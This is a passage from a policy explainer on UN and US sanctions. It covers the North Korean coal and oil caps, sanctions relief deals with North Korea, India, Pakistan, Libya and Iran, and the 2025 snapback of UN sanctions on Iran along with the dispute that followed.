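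The design came from American sanctions on Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States persuaded several of Iran's customers to cut their purchases by between 25% and 40%. 38 North doubted that the method would work for North Korean coal. Iran had about ten major customers, most of them state-controlled, whereas North Korea's coal went to hundreds of small firms in two Chinese border provinces. China had cut its purchases of Iranian oil by 25%, the least of any large customer, and the Council was now asking it to cut its coal purchases by more than 50%. The cap also depended on import figures that China supplied, and China could dispute the price of coal by using what its own companies had paid instead of the world price. A low price would have released China from the dollar limit, but not from the limit of 7.5 million tonnes.

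Later events support only part of this scepticism. Observers could use the cap to measure China's cooperation, though it could not force China to cooperate. Chinese customs recorded imports of about two million tonnes of North Korean coal in December 2016, twice the allowance for that month. But in February 2017 China suspended these imports for the rest of the year, months before 38 North had expected it to reach the annual cap.

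### From caps to bans in 2017

North Korea tested intercontinental missiles twice in July 2017, and in August the Council replaced the coal cap with a complete ban. Resolution 2371 also banned exports of iron, iron ore, lead and seafood, and closed ports to ships the committee had named. The cap had lasted only eight months, but it made the ban easier to adopt because China had already stopped buying coal for the year and could vote for the ban without interrupting active trade. A ban is also simpler to enforce because any North Korean coal in a port is evidence of a breach, while under a cap officials have to work out which cargo exceeded the limit.

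The sixth nuclear test followed in September. The United States asked for a full oil embargo, then settled for less to win Chinese and Russian votes. Resolution 2375, adopted eight days after the test, banned textile exports and new work permits for North Koreans abroad. The resolution also limited sales of refined petroleum, such as petrol and diesel, to 500,000 barrels for the rest of 2017 and two million barrels a year from January 2018, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. It froze each country's crude oil supply to North Korea at the level of the previous 12 months.

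The limit of two million barrels never came into force. After North Korea launched another intercontinental missile on 28 November, the Council adopted *Resolution 2397 (2017)* on 22 December, which cut the coming year's allowance to 500,000 barrels, or about 1,370 barrels a day. The previous ration had allowed the same amount for just three months. The table shows how the limits changed.

| Trade | Limit | Start | Resolution |
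|---|---|---|---|
| Coal exports | "Livelihood" sales only, with no fixed amount | March 2016 | 2270 |
| Coal exports | 1 million tonnes or $53.5 million for one month | 30 November 2016 | 2321 |
| Coal exports | 7.5 million tonnes or $400.9 million a year | January 2017 | 2321 |
| Coal exports | None allowed | August 2017 | 2371 |
| Refined petroleum imports | 500,000 barrels for three months | October 2017 | 2375 |
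| Refined petroleum imports | 2 million barrels a year | Planned for January 2018 | 2375 |
| Refined petroleum imports | 500,000 barrels a year | January 2018 | 2397 |
| Crude oil imports | Each supplier's total for the previous 12 months | September 2017 | 2375 |
| Crude oil imports | 4 million barrels a year | December 2017 | 2397 |

The Council was most lenient on crude oil. Its cap of four million barrels was roughly what China was thought to be sending through a pipeline already, so it stopped the supply from growing but did not reduce it. Cutting off the oil might have caused an economic collapse on China's border, which Beijing feared at least as much as a nuclear-armed neighbour. Russia also protected its own interest, securing an exemption for Russian coal shipped through the North Korean port of Rajin to other buyers.

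Resolution 2397 also banned North Korea from exporting food, machinery, electrical equipment and wood, and banned other countries from selling it industrial machinery, vehicles and metals. Governments had 24 months to send home all North Koreans earning income in their countries. They had to report on progress after 15 months, and explain why if fewer than half had left in the first year. According to the United Nations, the resolution added 16 people and one organisation to the sanctions list. Fourteen of the 16 people represented North Korean banks abroad.

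The law firm Steptoe described the resolutions of 2016 and 2017 as steps towards a complete economic embargo. Some exemptions remained for aid deliveries, diplomatic missions and spare parts for civilian airliners, and importers had 30 days to receive goods already under contract. But each round left the Council with fewer penalties to add later. By the end of 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's legal exports, and oil was the main penalty it had left.

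The Council tried to make that last threat more definite. After earlier tests it had promised only unspecified "significant" measures. In Resolution 2397 it decided that if North Korea tested another nuclear device or intercontinental missile, the Council "will take action to restrict further" the country's petroleum imports. North Korea launched an intercontinental missile in March 2022. Although the Council had named the trigger and the type of penalty in advance, it still needed a new vote to impose the penalty. Two months after the launch, the United States proposed lowering the refined petroleum cap to 375,000 barrels and the crude cap to three million. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the resolution.

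### Less trade, more weapons

The 2017 measures did far more damage to North Korea's trade than the previous ten years of sanctions. South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, put North Korean exports at about $2.8 billion in 2016 and about $240 million in 2018, a fall of more than 90%. Imports fell much less, to about $2.6 billion in 2018, because the Council had concentrated on restricting exports. North Korea's Covid-19 border closure, which cut trade further, did not begin until 2020, so it does not affect these figures. However, they cover only recorded trade, and some of the missing exports had moved to the black market.

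In December 2017, the Council noted that North Korea was exporting coal illegally and taking on fuel from other ships at sea, out of sight of port inspectors. Ships were also switching off the transponders that broadcast their position. The Panel of Experts then documented such voyages for years, using satellite images and shipping records. Illegal sales usually brought in less money than legal ones because buyers could demand a discount for the risk, but the illegal trade kept fuel coming in and some coal going out.

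North Korea's demands at its February 2019 summit with the United States in Hanoi were better evidence that the sanctions hurt. Its negotiators asked for the removal of the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017, and showed much less interest in the older bans on weapons and luxury goods. The talks failed because the two sides could not agree on what North Korea should give up in return.

The sanctions did not stop the weapons programme. North Korea tested one nuclear device before the first sanctions resolution and five more by September 2017. It resumed missile launches in 2019 and has since tested solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, which crews can launch with less warning than older liquid-fuelled ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 nuclear warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. When the Council adopted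 the coal cap, Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, said that no resolution was likely to persuade North Korea to stop straight away, according to The Independent.

The order of the steps probably contributed to this result. The Council began restricting coal only after the fourth test and oil only after the sixth, by which time North Korea could already build bombs and long-range missiles. A state that expects mild penalties at first has a reason to move quickly before any severe ones are imposed. Starting with severe measures might have avoided this problem, but China would almost certainly have vetoed them in 2006. The sanctions may still have slowed the programme by making parts and money harder to get, though nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without them.

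### The loss of the UN's investigators

The sanctions resolutions have no expiry date, but the Panel of Experts needed a new mandate every year, so any permanent member could end the monitoring without repealing the sanctions. Ford wrote in 2022 that China had been sheltering North Korea from UN efforts to investigate evasion. Russia had stronger reasons to do the same after it invaded Ukraine and began buying North Korean shells and missiles. The 2009 arms embargo forbids this trade, and the panel was investigating the shipments.

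On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions themselves, and its ambassador had said in 2006 that they should not continue indefinitely. The panel closed at the end of April, which left the sanctions committee without its own investigators, but the bans and caps stayed in force.

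In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue monitoring the sanctions outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, found that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, along with millions of artillery rounds, and that Russia had delivered more than a million barrels of refined petroleum to North Korea, at least twice the annual cap. A second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean hackers and the computer programmers who take remote jobs under false names. It estimated that the hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. That is about as much as all of North Korea's recorded exports in 2016, and limits on coal or textile exports could not have reduced it.

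The new team can publish evidence without risking a veto, and its members can share intelligence they might have withheld from a panel that included Russian and Chinese experts. But its 11 members are the United States and its allies or close partners, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings as partisan more easily than those of a UN body. The team also has no authority to demand answers from other governments or to add names to the UN list. It can show that Russia has broken the petroleum cap that Russia voted for in 2017, but only the Council can impose a penalty for that, and Russia can veto it.

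## How sanctions are eased

The UN Security Council has never lifted any of its main sanctions on North Korea. Governments have traded relief for nuclear concessions in other cases, as the United States did with Libya and Iran. The United States also eased sanctions on India and Pakistan, although both kept their nuclear weapons. Relief in these cases lasted anywhere from about two weeks to decades, depending partly on politics and partly on its legal form.

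### Forms of relief

A licence permits a transaction that a sanction would otherwise forbid, but leaves the sanction in force. A specific licence covers one applicant, such as a company that wants to sell aircraft, while a general licence covers anyone who meets its terms. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issues most of these licences and can revoke them without asking Congress.

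A waiver is a decision not to apply a sanction that the law requires. Several US laws on Iran let the president waive a sanction for 120 or 180 days at a time. The sanction returns unless the president renews the waiver, so ending this kind of relief requires no action.

Suspension pauses a sanction while the target meets certain conditions. The Security Council suspended its sanctions on Libya in April 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The Council ended them in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to compensate the victims' families.

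Termination removes the legal basis for a sanction, but how permanent that is depends on who imposed it. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and a successor can restore it just as easily. Barack Obama revoked several orders on Iran in 2016, and Donald Trump restored their main provisions in a new order in 2018. Repealing a statute is much harder to undo because Congress would have to pass the law again, but repeal is also the hardest form of relief for a president to promise.

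Governments can also remove people, companies or ships from a sanctions list, which frees their assets and lets others trade with them. Officials can usually put a name back quickly if they have legal grounds. Removing a country from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism is slower. If its government has not changed, the president must report to Congress 45 days in advance.

Governments usually prefer to ease sanctions in ways they can easily reverse, since the threat of losing the relief gives the target a reason to keep its side of the bargain. But the same threat makes the relief less valuable to the target because it discourages long-term investment. A company wouldn't build a refinery under a 60-day licence, though a trader might use one to buy a cargo of oil.

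### Fuel and reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 kept North Korea in the NPT after its first withdrawal notice. North Korea acted first, with one month to freeze its reactor and plutonium-separation plant at Yongbyon and stop building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors confirmed the freeze in November and monitored the site for the next eight years.

In return, the United States promised fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year, and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material. An international consortium was to build the reactors by a target date of 2003. There were no UN nuclear sanctions to lift, and the United States relaxed its own trade embargo only slightly at first. In January 1995 it allowed telephone links, some financial transactions and imports of magnesite, a mineral used in steelmaking. It did not open trade in most consumer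 goods until June 2000, after North Korea had stopped testing long-range missiles.

Both sides held back their most important concessions. North Korea did not have to let inspectors investigate its past plutonium production, the issue behind the 1993 crisis, until the consortium had built a large part of the first reactor. The consortium would not deliver the reactor's key nuclear parts until the inspectors were satisfied. This protected each side from being cheated, but a delay in construction would also delay the inspections.

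The reactor project fell years behind schedule, and workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Fuel oil shipments were often late, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for them. The consortium stopped the shipments in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and gave its second withdrawal notice the following month.

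The freeze at Yongbyon stopped North Korea from producing plutonium there for eight years, which later UN sanctions did not do. But inspectors could verify the freeze only at the sites it covered.

### Waivers for India and Pakistan

The Glenn Amendment triggered automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in May 1998, and Congress began to loosen them within two months. In July it exempted government credit for farm exports, largely because Pakistan was a major buyer of American wheat. In October it authorised the president to waive many of the other sanctions for a year.

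President Bill Clinton used this power before the end of 1998 to restore export credit and American bank lending to both countries. He also dropped US opposition to international loans for Pakistan, which was close to defaulting on its debts. In 1999 Congress gave the president lasting authority to waive the sanctions. President George W. Bush waived the rest eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan.

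American negotiators had asked India and Pakistan to sign the treaty banning all nuclear tests, stop producing material for bombs, limit their missiles and tighten export controls. Both governments promised not to test again, but neither signed the treaty or stopped producing material for bombs. Earthquake-monitoring stations could check that they were not testing, but inspectors verified nothing else in return for the waivers. The United States eased the sanctions mainly to protect its farm exports, prevent a financial collapse in Pakistan and, later, fight the war in Afghanistan.

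Highsmith, who worked on the case at the State Department, writes that both countries still lost foreign investment and that the damage lasted well after the sanctions ended. But a law designed to leave the president no choice had remained intact for only about two months. Another government considering a test could reasonably conclude that the penalty would depend on how much the United States needed its help.

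### Libya gives up its programme first

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. It handed over nearly everything before receiving much relief. In January 2004 American aircraft carried away its weapon designs and about 25 tonnes of documents and sensitive equipment. In March a ship took roughly 1,000 tonnes more. Verification was easier than in North Korea because Libya let the equipment leave the country instead of keeping it under inspection. IAEA inspectors also checked Libya's account of what it had bought and built.

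The United States eased its sanctions over the next two and a half years:

- In February 2004 it lifted its ban on travel to Libya and let American oil companies negotiate a return to their old fields.
- In April it issued a general licence for most trade and investment, including oil.
- In September it revoked the executive orders behind the trade embargo and released about $1.3 billion in frozen assets.
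- In June 2006 it removed Libya from the terrorism list, which ended further restrictions on aid and arms sales.

The last step took longest because it depended on Libya's record on terrorism, including an alleged plot to kill Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and Libya could not resolve those concerns by giving up its nuclear programme.

Libya had also made some of its payments conditional on sanctions relief. It promised the families $10 million for each of the 270 people killed at Lockerbie, with $4 million due when UN sanctions ended, $4 million when the United States ended its trade sanctions and $2 million when Libya came off the US terrorism list. The United States took Libya off the list after the deadline Libya had set, and the families did not receive the last instalment until a new settlement in 2008. Libya had given up its nuclear equipment at the start, so withholding money was one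 of its few remaining ways to press for the relief it expected.

### Dated milestones in the Iran deal

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was the most detailed of these exchanges. The parties had already tried trading steps on a smaller scale under an interim deal that began in January 2014. Under that deal, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in eight instalments over six months. Two of these, of $450 million each, depended on its progress in diluting its more highly enriched uranium. The parties extended the interim deal until the JCPOA took effect.

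| Milestone | Nuclear steps | Relief due |
|---|---|---|
| Interim deal, 20 January 2014 | Stop enriching uranium above 5%; dilute or convert the 20% stock | $4.2 billion over six months; suspension of sanctions on petrochemicals, gold trade and car making |
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Start dismantling equipment | None yet, but the United States and the EU prepared the legal documents |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Cut installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104; cut enriched uranium to under 300 kg; disable the core of the Arak reactor; accept wider inspections | End of most UN nuclear sanctions; EU and US relief on oil, banking, shipping, insurance, gold and cars; access to more than $50 billion in usable funds |
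| Five years after adoption, 18 October 2020 | Keep to the limits | End of the UN arms embargo |
| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 | Seek parliament's approval for permanent wider inspections | End of UN missile restrictions; end of more EU sanctions; US government to seek repeal of sanctions laws |
| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Some limits and inspections continue | End of the Security Council resolution behind the deal |

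Iran again acted first, but relief followed quickly. It sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 and filled the core of the Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium, with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA certified that Iran had taken the required steps, and the main sanctions relief began the same day. The United States also removed more than 400 people and organisations from its sanctions lists. Iran's frozen assets were nominally worth more than $100 billion, but the US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use only about half, because the rest was already committed or held in bad loans.

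American sanctions relief under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was temporary by design. Obama waived the sanctions laws and revoked executive orders, but the deal did not require the United States to seek repeal of the laws until 2023. This let him carry out the deal despite strong opposition in Congress. It also meant that at least one later president, and possibly two, would have to keep the relief in place before Congress was asked to make it permanent.

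### Why relief disappoints

Oil relief worked fairly well for Iran. Its crude exports roughly doubled, to more than two million barrels a day, and its economy grew quickly in the first year. Banking relief worked much less well. Large European banks remembered that in 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay the United States $8.9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

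A government can permit banks to deal with a country, but it cannot easily make the business worth the risk to them. In May 2016, US Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that they could do legitimate business with Iran. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had run the US Treasury's sanctions work, responded publicly that HSBC had no intention of taking on new Iranian business.

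Much of the risk to foreign companies came from sanctions that the JCPOA did not remove. American companies still could not do most business with Iran, and payments could not pass through the US financial system. Sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights also remained. A foreign company could face penalties even in an industry where the deal allowed trade, if its Iranian partner turned out to belong to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with large business interests.

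The overlap has grown since then. In 2019 the United States sanctioned Iran's central bank under its terrorism powers, so waiving the nuclear sanctions alone would no longer free the bank's money. OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), which governs Iranian oil sales, lists 11 sets of regulations and orders that could apply to those sales, including sanctions on terrorism, human rights abuses and Russia. Because these serve different purposes, a government that lifts one for nuclear reasons may face objections from people who care about another.

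The JCPOA gave Iran little protection against a new American president. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its main limits. The JCPOA was a political agreement, not a Senate-approved treaty, and Trump did not need a vote in Congress to leave. Companies had 90 days to end business with Iran in areas such as cars and gold, and 180 days for oil, shipping and most banking.

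Iran had agreed to buy 80 aircraft from Boeing and about 100 from Airbus. By the time the Treasury revoked the licences, Airbus had delivered three and Boeing none. The French oil company Total abandoned a gas project worth nearly $5 billion. European governments told their companies not to obey the restored US sanctions, and they set up a separate payment channel. But few companies would risk losing access to the American market, and the channel completed only one known transaction.

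Iran could not recover the trade benefits it had expected, but it could reverse many of its own concessions. It had stored most of its excess centrifuges instead of destroying them. Iran kept to the deal's limits at first and later resumed the activities the deal had banned (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Both sides had agreed to steps they could reverse, which made the deal easier to reach but also easier to abandon.

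### The 2026 memorandum

The United States and Iran tried a much quicker exchange in June 2026. Their Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding was supposed to end the war that had begun in February and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. It gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal, which they could extend by agreement. A senior American official called the sanctions relief a "dial" that Washington would turn up as Iran's behaviour improved, according to Pakistan Today's *US releases Islamabad MoU text with Iran* (2026).

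Under the text Iran Watch published as the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the United States would immediately waive sanctions on Iranian oil exports and the banking, insurance and transport they required. It would also lift its naval blockade of Iranian ports within 30 days. It promised to release Iran's frozen funds, though the two sides still had to agree on how. All other sanctions would end on a schedule they would negotiate as part of the final deal.

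In return, Iran would let commercial ships through the strait and keep its nuclear programme as it was. It would discuss its enriched uranium later, and the minimum outcome would be diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Talks on a final deal would start only once the ceasefire, shipping, oil and financial measures were under way. Under the JCPOA, Iran had completed its main nuclear steps before receiving oil relief, but this time it received the relief for a promise to leave its programme unchanged. Nobody could reliably check that promise. According to the Greek newspaper *Proto Thema*, a UN report dated 19 June said that the IAEA had carried out no on-site verification in Iran under the country's safeguards agreement.

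The United States had also promised more sanctions relief than it could deliver alone. The final deal was to end Security Council sanctions, among others, and four other countries have a veto there. *Proto Thema* reported that France called a nuclear agreement an essential condition for lifting sanctions. Germany wanted "concrete and verifiable" nuclear steps first. The EU can lift its own sanctions only if all its members agree, so France or Germany could have blocked that part of the relief.

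The oil relief lasted 16 days. Under the memorandum, waivers were to continue until the sanctions ended, but the general licence that OFAC issued on 21 June was due to expire on 21 August (National Law Review, *OFAC Rescinds Iranian Sanctions Relaxation Following Renewed Conflict*, 2026). OFAC revoked it on 7 July after Iran fired missiles at two commercial ships in the strait (JNS, *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*). Buyers had ten days to complete existing deals, but they could not load more oil and had to put payments to sanctioned Iranians into blocked accounts in the United States. Foreign companies again risked secondary sanctions (Mondaq, *OFAC Revokes Prior Authorization For Iranian Oil Transactions*, 2026).

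American officials had always described the relief as "performance-based", and by that standard the revocation was quick and clearly tied to Iran's conduct towards shipping. But the United States had used the same oil licence to reward Iran both for opening the strait and for freezing its nuclear programme, so withdrawing it over the ship attacks left Iran with much less reason to keep the nuclear promise.

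Trump said on 8 July that the memorandum was over, and the blockade resumed on 13 July, according to the Russian magazine *Expert*. The 60 days ran out in mid-August without an extension. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reported that the planned negotiations never took place, but Turkey's Anadolu news agency, cited in UA.News' *Pakistan continues efforts to bring US and Iran back to talks*, said the negotiations had started but stalled over security guarantees and shipping. The United States widened its sanctions on 24 August but held back the most severe ones, according to *Iran vows to resist widened US sanctions, says Washington seeks talks* (Ghania and Lawder, 2026).

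The United States and Iran were discussing another phased deal by late September, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. In October Iran proposed a two-day exchange, which Al-Ahed News' *Araghchi* describes. On the first day the United States would end hostilities and the blockade, lift oil sanctions and release Iran's frozen assets. On the second, Iran would reopen the strait and the two sides would begin negotiations on issues including Iran's nuclear programme. Washington would have given up much of its economic pressure before nuclear talks started. But Iran had just seen the United States withdraw relief within weeks. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked in November what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tehran Demands Guarantees Before Any Future Agreements With Washington*.

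By early December 2026 the memorandum was no longer in force and no replacement was close. Araghchi had said it was "no longer on the table", though Iran still accepted many of its terms as a basis for a deal. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer wanted an agreement "in any way, shape or form", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Qatar said it was still helping the two sides communicate, and on 4 December Pakistan again offered to host talks, Vestnik Kavkaza reported.

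## How lifted sanctions are reimposed

The United States revoked Iran's oil licence in July 2026 without needing anyone else's consent. The UN Security Council, however, normally has to adopt a new resolution to restore a lifted sanction, which takes nine votes and no veto. When Western governments negotiated the 2015 Iran deal, they worried that Russia or China could block the return of UN sanctions if Iran cheated after they had ended. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure, now called snapback, that restores the sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The Council adopted it in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal.

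### The clause in Resolution 2231

Any state in the deal can start the process. In 2015, those states were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Iran. To do so, a state notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments. Neither the resolution nor the deal defines that phrase. The state does not need an IAEA finding or another government's support.

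The deal also had a slower process for settling disputes. A complaint went to a commission of all the parties, and could then go to their foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both at the same time. This could take up to 35 days, or longer if the parties agreed. A state that was still dissatisfied could turn to the Council, and was supposed to describe its earlier efforts to settle the matter.

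A notification starts a 30-day period. Any Council member can submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly, must submit one and put it to a vote before the 30 days end. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

Under this procedure, a veto helps the states that want sanctions. Russia can normally protect Iran by vetoing a resolution, but here the draft resolution would continue sanctions relief, so a Russian vote against it would only help bring the sanctions back. To protect Iran, Russia would have to find nine votes for the draft and persuade the United States, Britain and France not to veto it.

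| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | A Council member proposes sanctions | One state in the deal notifies the Council of a serious breach |
| What the Council votes on | Whether to impose sanctions | Whether to continue relief |
| What nine votes and no veto achieve | Sanctions begin | Sanctions stay lifted |
| What happens if the draft fails | No new sanctions | The old sanctions return after 30 days |
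| Whom a veto helps | The target | States that want sanctions back |
| How severe the sanctions are | Whatever the Council can agree on | Everything in the old resolutions |

Snapback restores all the old measures together, so it is not a graduated sanction. A government could not, for example, restore only the arms embargo to punish a modest breach. Iran had also said in the deal that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop complying. This may help explain why the European governments waited until 2025 to use the clause, although Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019.

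### The American attempt of 2020

The United States was the first to try to use snapback, two years after it had left the deal. In August 2020 it asked the Council to extend the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to end that October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members abstained. Six days later the United States notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

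The other members objected that the United States was no longer a participant. Trump's 2018 memorandum was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States replied that it had left only a non-binding political arrangement. It argued that Resolution 2231 was a separate instrument, which named the United States as a participant and gave it a fixed right to start snapback.

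Thirteen of the other 14 members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected this argument. Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, declined to submit the draft resolution that the clause calls for. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government acted on this. The Secretary-General said he could not restore the sanctions committee while the legal position was uncertain. President Joe Biden's administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

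The American attempt failed even though nobody could veto it, because the procedure needed the Council's president to put the draft to a vote and UN officials to restore the list of sanctioned people and organisations. They would not act on a notification that nearly the whole Council considered invalid.

### The European notification of 2025

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) had never left the deal. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. *Iran* (2025), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, sets out their grounds. Iran held more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. It was also running thousands of advanced centrifuges and had cut back the monitoring it had accepted.

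The E3 had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They said Iran had not engaged with the offer. Davenport reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he had made progress with France on a compromise, but that France could not get American approval. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections might resume. The E3 thought the agreement was insufficient because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites.

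South Korea held the Council presidency in September and, unlike Indonesia in 2020, submitted the draft to continue sanctions relief. The Council voted on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported the draft, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short of adoption, so the Western permanent members did not need their vetoes.

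Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and the resolution for six months, until 18 April 2026. An early Russian version would also have barred the Council from considering the matter during the extension, preventing the E3 from using snapback. Russia and China dropped that provision, but Western members still objected that the proposal required nothing of Iran in return. The Council rejected the extension on 26 September, also by nine votes to four with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

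The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT. Some accounts therefore give the date as 28 September. The measures came from six resolutions that the Council had adopted between 2006 and 2010:

- an embargo on Iranian arms exports and on sales of heavy weapons to Iran
- a ban on supplying Iran with nuclear and missile technology
- a ban on Iranian tests of ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons
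- a demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment and plutonium separation
- asset freezes and travel bans on people and organisations linked to the programmes
- inspections of suspicious Iranian cargo, and restrictions on financial services that could help the programmes

The demand that Iran stop enriching uranium went much further than the 2015 deal, which had allowed enrichment at low levels. The sanctions were meant to restore inspectors' access, but Iran responded by suspending its new arrangement with the IAEA, and inspectors initially lost some of the access they had just negotiated.

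### The dispute over validity

Russia, China and Iran deny that any of these sanctions are in force. They argue that the E3 had no right to use the snapback clause, and that Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025. But under the resolution's terms, the expiry would not end UN sanctions that snapback had already restored. The dispute therefore depends on whether the E3's notification was valid.

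The three governments objected to it in a joint letter on 2 September 2025. They said that the E3 had sided with the United States after Washington left the deal, had kept national sanctions that the E3 should have lifted, and had not exhausted the deal's dispute process. The E3 did keep some sanctions beyond October 2023, when the deal's timetable called for their removal. International lawyers recognise a general principle that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement while disregarding its own duties. The International Court of Justice applied a version of this principle in 1971, when it advised that South Africa had lost its mandate to govern Namibia.

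Opponents of the notification also have a more technical argument, based on the dispute process. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) argues that snapback has to begin with a complaint under the deal, before anyone notifies the Council. The E3 made such a complaint in January 2020, but they and their critics disagree about whether the E3 ever completed the process.

France, Germany and Britain (the E3) say they kept their sanctions because Iran had been breaking the nuclear deal since 2019. France told the Security Council in March 2026 that it had never violated its own obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Britain argued before the September 2025 vote that the snapback clause only requires a participant to notify the Council that it believes there has been significant non-performance.

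The E3 have the better case on the wording. Resolution 2231 does not require the notifying state to have complied with the deal itself, and such a condition would have let a violator escape the clause easily after the American withdrawal disrupted the deal. Russia and China have a stronger argument about fairness, since Iran kept to the main limits for a year after the United States took away most of the benefits. No court has ruled on the question, but UN officials treat the sanctions as valid and have restored the sanctions committee's website and list of names.

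In *Snapback*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, Darya Dolzikova writes that permanent members of the Security Council have often blocked its decisions or evaded sanctions they had voted for. But she could find no previous case in which one had refused to accept the result of a Council vote. Dolzikova had earlier argued for using snapback.

### A committee that cannot meet

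Snapback also revived the 1737 Committee, which Resolution 1737 created in 2006 to oversee the sanctions on Iran. All 15 Council members sit on it and decide by consensus, so Russia and China can each block its work. Both refused to accept a chair for it. The disagreement prevented the Council from choosing chairs for its other committees in 2026, and Pakistan suggested handling the 1737 Committee separately so the others could proceed.

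The Iran committee held no meetings between late September 2025 and early March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It received nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none. Russia and China replied each time that they did not recognise the committee. The requests, though few, are evidence that some governments treated the freeze as binding.

When the United States held the presidency in March, it drafted a report on the committee's work. Russia and China blocked it, then tried to stop the Council from discussing the subject on 12 March. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, however, and the Council voted to hold the debate by 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The vote was the same on 9 June, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Al-Ahed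 News, a Lebanese outlet relaying Iran's state news agency, reported the same count for a vote on 27 October, after the IAEA's Board had referred Iran to the Council.

The majority could therefore discuss the sanctions but could not get the committee to function. In April Russia and China rejected an American request to update the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). That month they also rejected eight candidates for the committee's Panel of Experts, whose investigators were supposed to track violations, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). In June Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions until the Council settled the dispute.

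The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026. Renewing it required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto. Both vetoed a one-year renewal on 17 September, while 11 members voted for it and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that France defended the panel's legal basis, while Russia insisted that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. The vetoes ended the panel before the Council had approved any members for it.

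Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly in FCDO's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* that the sanctions still bind every UN member, even without the panel. But violations are now harder to establish. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, alleged on 1 October that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such transfers would probably break the restored arms embargo. A UN panel could have investigated the claim and published its evidence. Waltz said the United States would form a monitoring group with other countries, as it had done for North Korea, but did not explain how the group would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

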